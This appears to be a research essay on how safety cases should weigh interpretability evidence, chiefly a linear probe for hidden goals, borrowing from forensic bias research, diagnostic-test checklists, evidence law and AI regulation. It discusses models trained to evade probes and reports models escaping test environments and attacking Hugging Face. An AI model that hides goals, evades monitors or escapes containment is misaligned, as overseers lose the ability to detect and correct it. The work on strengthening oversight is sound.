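All these calculations assume that the probe's result and the audit's result were obtained independently. That may not be true if the analyst who interprets the probe already knows what the audit found. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues told an AI judge what the hidden behaviour was, then had it decide whether each tool's output was strong evidence of that behaviour. They note that this is easier than working out the behaviour from the output. This is a sensible way to measure a tool, but for the same reason, an analyst who knows that a model cheated may find a feature that seems to explain the cheating, whether or not it does.

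Fingerprint examiners made this kind of mistake in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The print came from another man, Ouhnane Daoud. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General found that the two men's prints had as many as ten features in similar positions. Mayfield had turned up in a search of a database covering more than 47 million people, and a search that large is likely to find somebody with a confusingly similar print.

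The first examiner had also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. Before seeing it, he marked seven features in the print from Madrid. Afterwards he changed five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, though four of those five had been right. He also marked five features that had no counterpart in Daoud's prints. The FBI didn't require a record of the first reading, so investigators had to rely on the marks he made for the database search. Two more FBI examiners agreed with him, but a panel of outside experts concluded that knowing his verdict had tainted their checks.

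In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used the case to test five other examiners. Each received a pair of prints that they had themselves declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them it was the pair from the Mayfield error, but asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one still saw a match. The study was very small and the false story was unusually strong. No comparison group re-examined old cases without the story, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. In another early experiment, described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners changed 17% of their own judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed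 or had an alibi.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers the objection that context makes decisions more accurate with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches and so increases the risk of convicting an innocent person. In a safety case, the audit's result is relevant to whether the AI model has a hidden goal, but if the analyst uses it, it counts twice, because the reviewer already takes it into account when combining the two results.

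This could change the decision in the running example. Suppose an analyst who knows that the audit was clean dismisses half of the probe's flags, whether they are right or wrong. The probe's effective sensitivity then falls from 75% to 37.5%. The probability of a hidden goal after two clean results is 1.1%, but a reviewer who uses the trial's error rates will calculate 0.5% and approve the release.

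### Record each reading before revealing the next

The remedy in forensic science is linear sequential unmasking. In the version that *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes, examiners first study the print from the crime scene and write down what they see and how sure they are. They see the suspect's print only after that. They may then revise their first reading within limits. If they want to change a confident judgment, another examiner who doesn't know the earlier conclusions may have to review it. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory has since put more emphasis on working in this order, partly because of the Mayfield case.

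A later version of the method covers other kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool that helps laboratories to apply it. For an interpretability analysis, the procedure could be:

1. A coordinator who interprets neither method keeps the two sets of results apart.
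2. The analysts receive the probe's scores first and apply the threshold from the trial. They then read feature labels or an oracle's answers, and leave the transcripts until last, because a transcript may reveal the misbehaviour.
3. After each step they record a flag, a clean result or an unclear reading, with their reasons and their confidence. The audit team records its own conclusions without seeing any of this.
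4. The coordinator then reveals both results. Analysts may add a revised reading but can't delete the first one, which is the one that goes into any calculation. If they revise a confident reading, somebody who has seen neither result makes a fresh one.
5. The coordinator logs every disagreement, the explanations that people proposed, the follow-ups and the outcome.

The developer can still use flags to design new tests, but only after the audit team has recorded its conclusions on the original scenarios. If an AI agent interprets the probe, the developer can start a copy that has never seen the audit. Over time, the log will show which method was usually right when they disagreed, but not how often both were wrong.

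### Should a clean result ever support a release?

Some developers or reviewers may prefer a one-way rule, under which a flag can block a release but a clean result can never count in favour of one. This is reasonable because nobody knows how sensitive the probe is to accidental goals. If its sensitivity were 30%, a clean result would lower the 1.6% left after the audit only to 1.3%. The rule also prevents a weak tool from making up for a poor audit.

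But the rule is inconsistent as a statement about probability, because if a flag raises the probability of a hidden goal, a clean result must lower it at least slightly. The rule makes sense only as a restriction on safety cases, which keeps them from relying on a clean result when nobody can say how much it lowers the probability.

Letting either tool block a release also causes more false alarms. Among 1,000 models, 50 of which have a hidden goal, the audit alone would block 35 of the 50 and about 48 of the others. If the probe can block models too, and the two tools' errors are independent, together they would block 46 of the 50 and about 138 of the others. Adding the probe therefore causes about eight needless delays for each extra hidden goal caught. That is worthwhile if a wrongful release does 100 times as much harm as a delay. But false alarms increase as the developer adds tools.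 If ten tools each had a false positive rate of 10% and erred independently, 65% of models without a hidden goal would be flagged by at least one tool.

Under the one-way rule, interpretability can only delay a release, so a developer can avoid delays by running fewer tools or none. It would also prefer tools that rarely flag anything, and would gain nothing by making them more sensitive. The same pressure could affect what companies publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the company for revealing alarming information in August 2026 that it didn't have to disclose. If every such finding automatically blocked a release, companies would have a strong reason not to look for more.

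The rule is still a sensible default for claims that a model has no hidden goal, provided that developers can't choose whether to run the tools. They should fix the tools and thresholds in advance, and treat a missing analysis as an unresolved doubt. A flag should start an investigation, with written conditions for lifting the block, instead of ending the project. For narrower claims, such as that a model doesn't falsify test results, the developer may be able to measure the probe's sensitivity on real cases. If so, a clean result should count towards release, which would give developers a reason to build better tools.

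## Review the case: what an assessor or regulator should require

The developer chooses the test models, runs the trial and decides what to report before a reviewer sees the probe's result. Omissions may matter more than the reported figures. Medical journals have the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests, and they address it by telling researchers what a report must contain.

### A checklist from medicine

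*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a study of a diagnostic test should report. Many would apply to any medical study. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* picks out some that are specific to tests, such as the intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result, whether the people reading the test were blinded, and what happened to missing results.

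A study can report all of this and still be badly designed. QUADAS-2, a second tool, helps reviewers judge the design. It covers how researchers chose the patients, ran the test, established the true diagnosis and kept track of everyone. Reviewers are expected to adapt its questions, and *Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosis of Mandibular Involvement* lists the ones that its own reviewers kept. Most need only small changes to fit a trial on AI models:

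| Question for the developer | Running example |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use before running the probe? | Yes, to choose further tests |
| Who chose the test models, and how? | The developer, by hand |
| Did you avoid comparing obvious cases with obvious non-cases? | No |
| Did you fix the threshold before the trial? | Yes |
| Did the people reading the probe's output know which models had planted goals? | Yes |
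| How many labels could be wrong? | Up to 4 of the 24 planted and 2 of the 30 ordinary models |
| Did you label and test the same version of each model? | Yes, according to the logs |
| Did you count every model, including failed runs and unclear readings? | Yes, all 54 |
| How closely do the test models resemble the one you want to deploy? | Similar base models, but every hidden goal was planted |

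The third question is about what doctors call a case-control design. Every trial on planted-behaviour models has this design, and will until someone finds a supply of models with real hidden goals. A reviewer should therefore treat a "no" as a limit on what the trial can show, not as a reason to send it back. Studies of new medical tests often have the same weakness. *Non-coding RNAs as diagnostic biomarkers for preeclampsia* applied QUADAS-2 to 40 studies and found that 39 had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they chose patients, mainly because they used a case-control design or hadn't enrolled patients consecutively. A quarter had a high risk of bias because of poor blinding and vague thresholds, both of which the developer can fix.

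Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items. The raters agreed only moderately on which items a study had reported. A regulator should return incomplete entries and have two people fill in the checklist separately.

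Newer versions of these tools have useful additions. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that reviewers using QUADAS-3 judge each estimate separately. This suits the probe, whose false positive rate is much easier to establish than its sensitivity. For claims that one test is better than another, reviewers can use a companion tool, QUADAS-C, to check whether researchers gave both tests to the same patients or assigned each patient a test at random. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* says that STARD-AI covers where the data came from, how people labelled it and whether anyone evaluated the system on outside data. For a probe, the reviewer should ask which texts the developer used to compute its direction. If the developer also used those texts to plant the goals, the trial will overstate how well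 the probe works.

### Exclude weak evidence or grade it?

US federal courts decide whether to admit expert testimony before anyone weighs it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the opinion applies them reliably to the case. The amendment was mostly meant to correct the many judges who had left doubts about an expert's data for the jury to weigh, which the drafting committee said was wrong. Once testimony passes this test, any remaining objections affect only its weight. GRADE instead admits weak evidence and labels it as weak.

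Ajeya Cotra (2026) defends strict rules of evidence in *Science and speculation*. Courts ignore rumours that a perfectly rational person would take into account, and science is similarly conservative, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. But this strictness lets people with very different priors agree about the strongest evidence. That would be valuable in a safety case, where reviewers may never agree on how likely the model was to have a hidden goal to begin with.

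But a rule like 702 would work badly for the probe. A reviewer who excluded its results as unproven would exclude its flags too, and a board would never hear about a result that raised the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to 28%. The rule could also admit too much. Reviewers with a 30% transfer doubt are 70% confident that the trial's error rates apply to the new model, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. Yet with that much doubt, a clean result leaves a 2.5% probability of a hidden goal, above the company's 1% limit.

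An assessor should admit all the evidence to the file but restrict what each item can support. The board should see every flag, whatever its grade. A clean result should count towards a claim of absence only if the developer has shown that it is reliable enough, and the deployment limit should determine how much confidence is required. In the running example, transfer doubt must be below 19%. The part of Rule 702 most worth copying is its burden of proof, which here would require the developer to show that the probe works on this model rather than leaving the reviewer to show that it fails.

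### When an error rate expires

A new generation of model has different activations, so the developer has to compute a new direction for the linear probe, and the old trial did not test that new probe. A change in training method can matter as much. In the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, activation oracles were less than half as accurate on models that had learned a quirk second-hand. Longer sessions or new software tools can also take a model outside the conditions of the trial.

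Laboratories re-test both after changes and on a schedule. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that many forensic laboratories follow, requires laboratories to check whether a change to a validated method affects its validation and, if so, to validate the method again. US clinical laboratories must check the calibration of many of their tests at least every six months and after replacing critical parts. The FBI's standards for DNA laboratories require analysts to take a proficiency test twice a year.

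The US Food and Drug Administration normally requires a new review for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would be impractical for AI software that manufacturers retrain often, so the agency lets them submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they expect to make and how they will validate each one. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

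An AI developer could agree a similar plan with its reviewer:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| New base model | Build a new probe and run a full trial |
| New training method | Run a full trial, including goals planted by the new method |
| More fine-tuning of a familiar kind | Re-test on 10 planted-behaviour models and some harmless variants |
| Anyone used the probe's output in training | Use a different tool that had no part in training |
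| Six months without any change | Re-test on 10 models with newly designed planted goals |

Ten models are enough to detect a collapse in sensitivity. Suppose the probe passes the re-test if it flags at least six of the ten. A probe that still catches 75% of planted goals will pass about 92% of the time, and one that catches only 30% will pass about 5% of the time. The re-test will often miss a smaller drop, since a probe that catches 60% would still pass 63% of the time. The six-monthly re-test is needed even if nobody has altered the model, because researchers will have found new ways to plant and hide goals since the last one.

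### Keep some tools out of training

Training a model not to set off a probe can remove a hidden goal or teach the model to hide it better. Of the 2,000 hypothetical models used earlier, 100 have a hidden goal, and the probe flags 75 of those. Suppose a developer trains every flagged model until the probe no longer flags it, and that this removes the goal from 50 of the 75 but only hides it in the other 25. All 2,000 models now pass, but 50 of them (2.5%) still have a hidden goal, including 25 that the probe missed at first and 25 that learned to evade it.

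The training was worthwhile because it halved the number of hidden goals. But every model now gets a clean result, so a clean result is no longer evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal. A reviewer who applied the trial's error rates to the 5% prior would calculate a 1.4% probability of a hidden goal. A reviewer who lowered the prior to 2.5% because of the training, and also counted the clean result, would get 0.7%.

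A tool's clean results can also become weaker evidence when the developer doesn't use the tool in training. Suppose the probe flags one version of the model, so the developer discards it, trains another from the same data and gets a clean result. If any hidden goal would have come from the shared data, either both versions have it or neither does, so the flag on the first is also evidence about the second. If the probe's errors are independent, the probability that the second version has a hidden goal is about 10%, rather than the 1.4% implied by the clean result alone. After two flagged versions and then a clean one, it is 45%. The safety case must therefore list every version that the tool examined, including those the developer abandoned.

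A held-out tool is one that the developer doesn't use in training or to choose between versions, and runs only at the end. In the example of the 2,000 models, suppose a held-out tool catches 20 of the 50 remaining goals and flags 10% of the other models. A clean result would modestly lower the probability of a remaining goal, from 2.5% to 1.7%. To measure this gain, the developer needs to try the held-out tool on models that it has deliberately trained to evade the first tool. The held-out tool should also use different data and preferably a different method, so that the two tools don't fail on the same models.

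Even a held-out tool provides slightly weaker evidence each time the developer sees a flag, changes the training and runs the tool again, because the tool's results have then influenced the training. An outside assessor could hold the tool instead, run it at agreed points and count the runs.

In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire, assess its models from within the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is a good use of interpretability, and may improve safety more than a final inspection would. But if researchers change the training because of what Goodfire finds,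 a later clean result from the same tools would be weak evidence for a safety case.

### What the law and official guidance require

None of the main laws or official guidance requires a developer to use interpretability, or says how much weight it should have.

| | Status in December 2026 | Interpretability | Quality of evidence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with duties that the AI Act imposes | Evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate | Evaluations must be valid and reproducible | Required, with exceptions |
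| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not mentioned | Developers publish summaries, which must not be misleading | Developers disclose how far they used it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Not mentioned | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and advice, not binding | Needs separate evidence that the tool is accurate | A search that found nothing counts only if it was reliable | The institute tests models by agreement |

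The EU code is the most demanding of these. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is sound for the models tested) and external validity (the result carries over to real use). The code mentions planted-behaviour models as one possible method. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

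The code also requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A company that relied on the probe would have a strong reason to list a change in training method there. Companies must update their reports if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of their evaluations.

California's law applies its fullest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around oversight. The internal-use duty is relevant to the running example, in which the model will work as a coding agent inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU and Californian rules, covers internal use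 only "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight. The Californian law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could arguably break that rule by publishing "interpretability analysis found no evidence of hidden goals" without disclosing a known 25% miss rate.

A duty to follow one's own framework is weak if the framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so loose that readers often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. New York's law won't do much to change this, because amendments agreed at signing brought it close to California's. It does require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California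 normally allows 15 days.

Other sources give reviewers less guidance. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI. AISI wrote in its 2024 research agenda that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time, and that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists linear probes among methods for detecting unwanted behaviour. It describes testing safeguards one at a time to find each one's weaknesses, then together to see how the whole system performs.

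For now, a reviewer has to rely on contracts, company policy or their own insistence to get most of what they should require of interpretability evidence.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". But the company admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

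OpenAI's guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it, and monitors what it does. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary, another staff member must write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a new problem that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

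Such a process would improve the treatment of interpretability evidence. Whoever writes the dissenting report could ask for the probe's miss rate, list unresolved doubts and recalculate the result with a different prior. Under the rule about invalidated cases, an error rate would also stop being valid after a failed re-test, if the company counts that failure as a new problem. But under the guidelines, monitors should catch a high share of *known* kinds of misbehaviour, and a hidden goal that arose by accident may be of a kind nobody has seen.

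Everyone with a veto works for the company. If three leaders would each stop a dangerous run half the time, and they judged independently, the run would go ahead one time in eight. If they all relied on the same briefing and felt the same pressure to release, it could go ahead nearly half the time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes an example of this pressure. Two employees warned executives by email months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and the executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time. With a dissenting report, the executives would at least have had to reply in writing.

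It also has to be safe to dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni are safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Still, a regulator shouldn't rely on a dissenting report unless its author is protected from retaliation, and a report from outside the company would be safer.

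OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors is a step towards that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether training rewards subversion (attempts to undermine the developer's control), whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. The assessors should start with the last question, because its answer determines how much to trust the others.

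The pilot's terms show what else a reviewer should negotiate. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access looks much narrower than the "employee level" that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security hole, but a report on interpretability evidence should also include the result from before the fix, because otherwise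 readers will see only the clean result that followed.

### Publish the evidence or verify the claims?

Three days before OpenAI published its guidelines, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence, including from outside investigators who work like scientists and publish as much of their data as they can.

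Cotra sees three benefits. Companies could copy each other's methods in enough detail to find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from going faster, could join the argument about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She accepts that secrecy and limited staff will always leave gaps. METR's own report on how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face described its methods but didn't include its prompts.

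Her argument is particularly strong for interpretability. An auditor could verify that the probe produced a clean result, that the developer ran it correctly and that the trial's figures were accurate, and still not know whether the probe can detect a goal that arose by accident. The only way to find out is to run more experiments. If developers published their scores and trial designs, other researchers could look for training methods on which the probe fails.

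Published evidence still needs to be verified. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system a company tested is the one it released, or that its transcripts are complete. She contrasts this with operating systems, where anyone can rebuild the software from its source and compare a digital fingerprint. Reviewers should therefore both verify simple facts, such as versions, dates and the number of runs, and publish the evidence on harder questions so that others can argue about it.

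Publishing a tool can conflict with keeping it out of training, because a developer could train against a published probe, even by accident if its details end up in training data. The assessor can publish the tool's error rates and the full table of results immediately, and release the tool itself after replacing it.

Feakins and colleagues at York argue that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Treating a safety case as a single document to confirm also invites a complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

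Supporters of the existing approach can answer part of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, although Feakins and colleagues think that paper and others gave the earlier stages too little attention. OpenAI's guidelines now apply the idea to training. The Hugging Face incident supports the York view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

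In the running example, the developer should run the probe on versions of the model saved throughout training and keep the scores. If the scores jumped after a particular batch of training tasks, investigators could examine that batch, which they couldn't identify from a single reading of the finished model. The developer may well want to act on what the probe finds during training, so it also needs a separate tool held out for the final assessment.

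### A template for an interpretability entry

The entry below is about a page long. It assumes the developer in the running example has answered the doubts about the model's version and about training against the probe, and has not discarded any flagged versions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Model and tool** | Digital fingerprint of the model, version of the probe, layer, threshold and date of the run |
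| **Use** | To choose further behavioural tests. The company does not rely on this result to show that the model has no hidden goal. |
| **Result** | No flag. No unclear readings. |
| **Trial** | Flagged 18 of 24 models with planted goals (75%, 95% confidence interval 53% to 90%) and 3 of 30 ordinary models (10%, interval 2% to 27%) |
| **Weaknesses of the trial** | The developer chose the models, and the staff reading the probe knew which had planted goals. Up to 4 of the 24 may have had only a reflex, and up to 2 of the 30 may have had a goal nobody planted. |
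| **Certainty** | Very low for sensitivity to goals that arose by accident. Low for the false positive rate. |
| **Weight (details in appendix)** | With a 5% prior, a clean result leaves 1.4% at the trial's error rates, or 2.5% with a 30% chance that the probe can't detect goals in this model. |
| **Overlap with other evidence** | Not measured. The clean audit alone leaves 1.6%. Adding the probe leaves between 0.5% and 1.5% at the trial's error rates. |
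| **Use in training** | None. The probe examined only this version, once. No held-out tool was available. |
| **Open doubts** | Accidental goals may look different from planted ones. A goal may have been inactive in the sessions examined. |
| **Dissent** | A reviewer from outside the team objected to an earlier draft that listed this result among the reasons for deployment. The developer removed it. |
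| **Outside access** | The assessor has the model, logs and all scores. The company publishes the full table of trial results. |
| **Expires** | After six months, or earlier if the company changes the base model or training method, or uses the probe's output in training |
| **Effect on the decision** | None. The case for deployment has to stand without this entry. |
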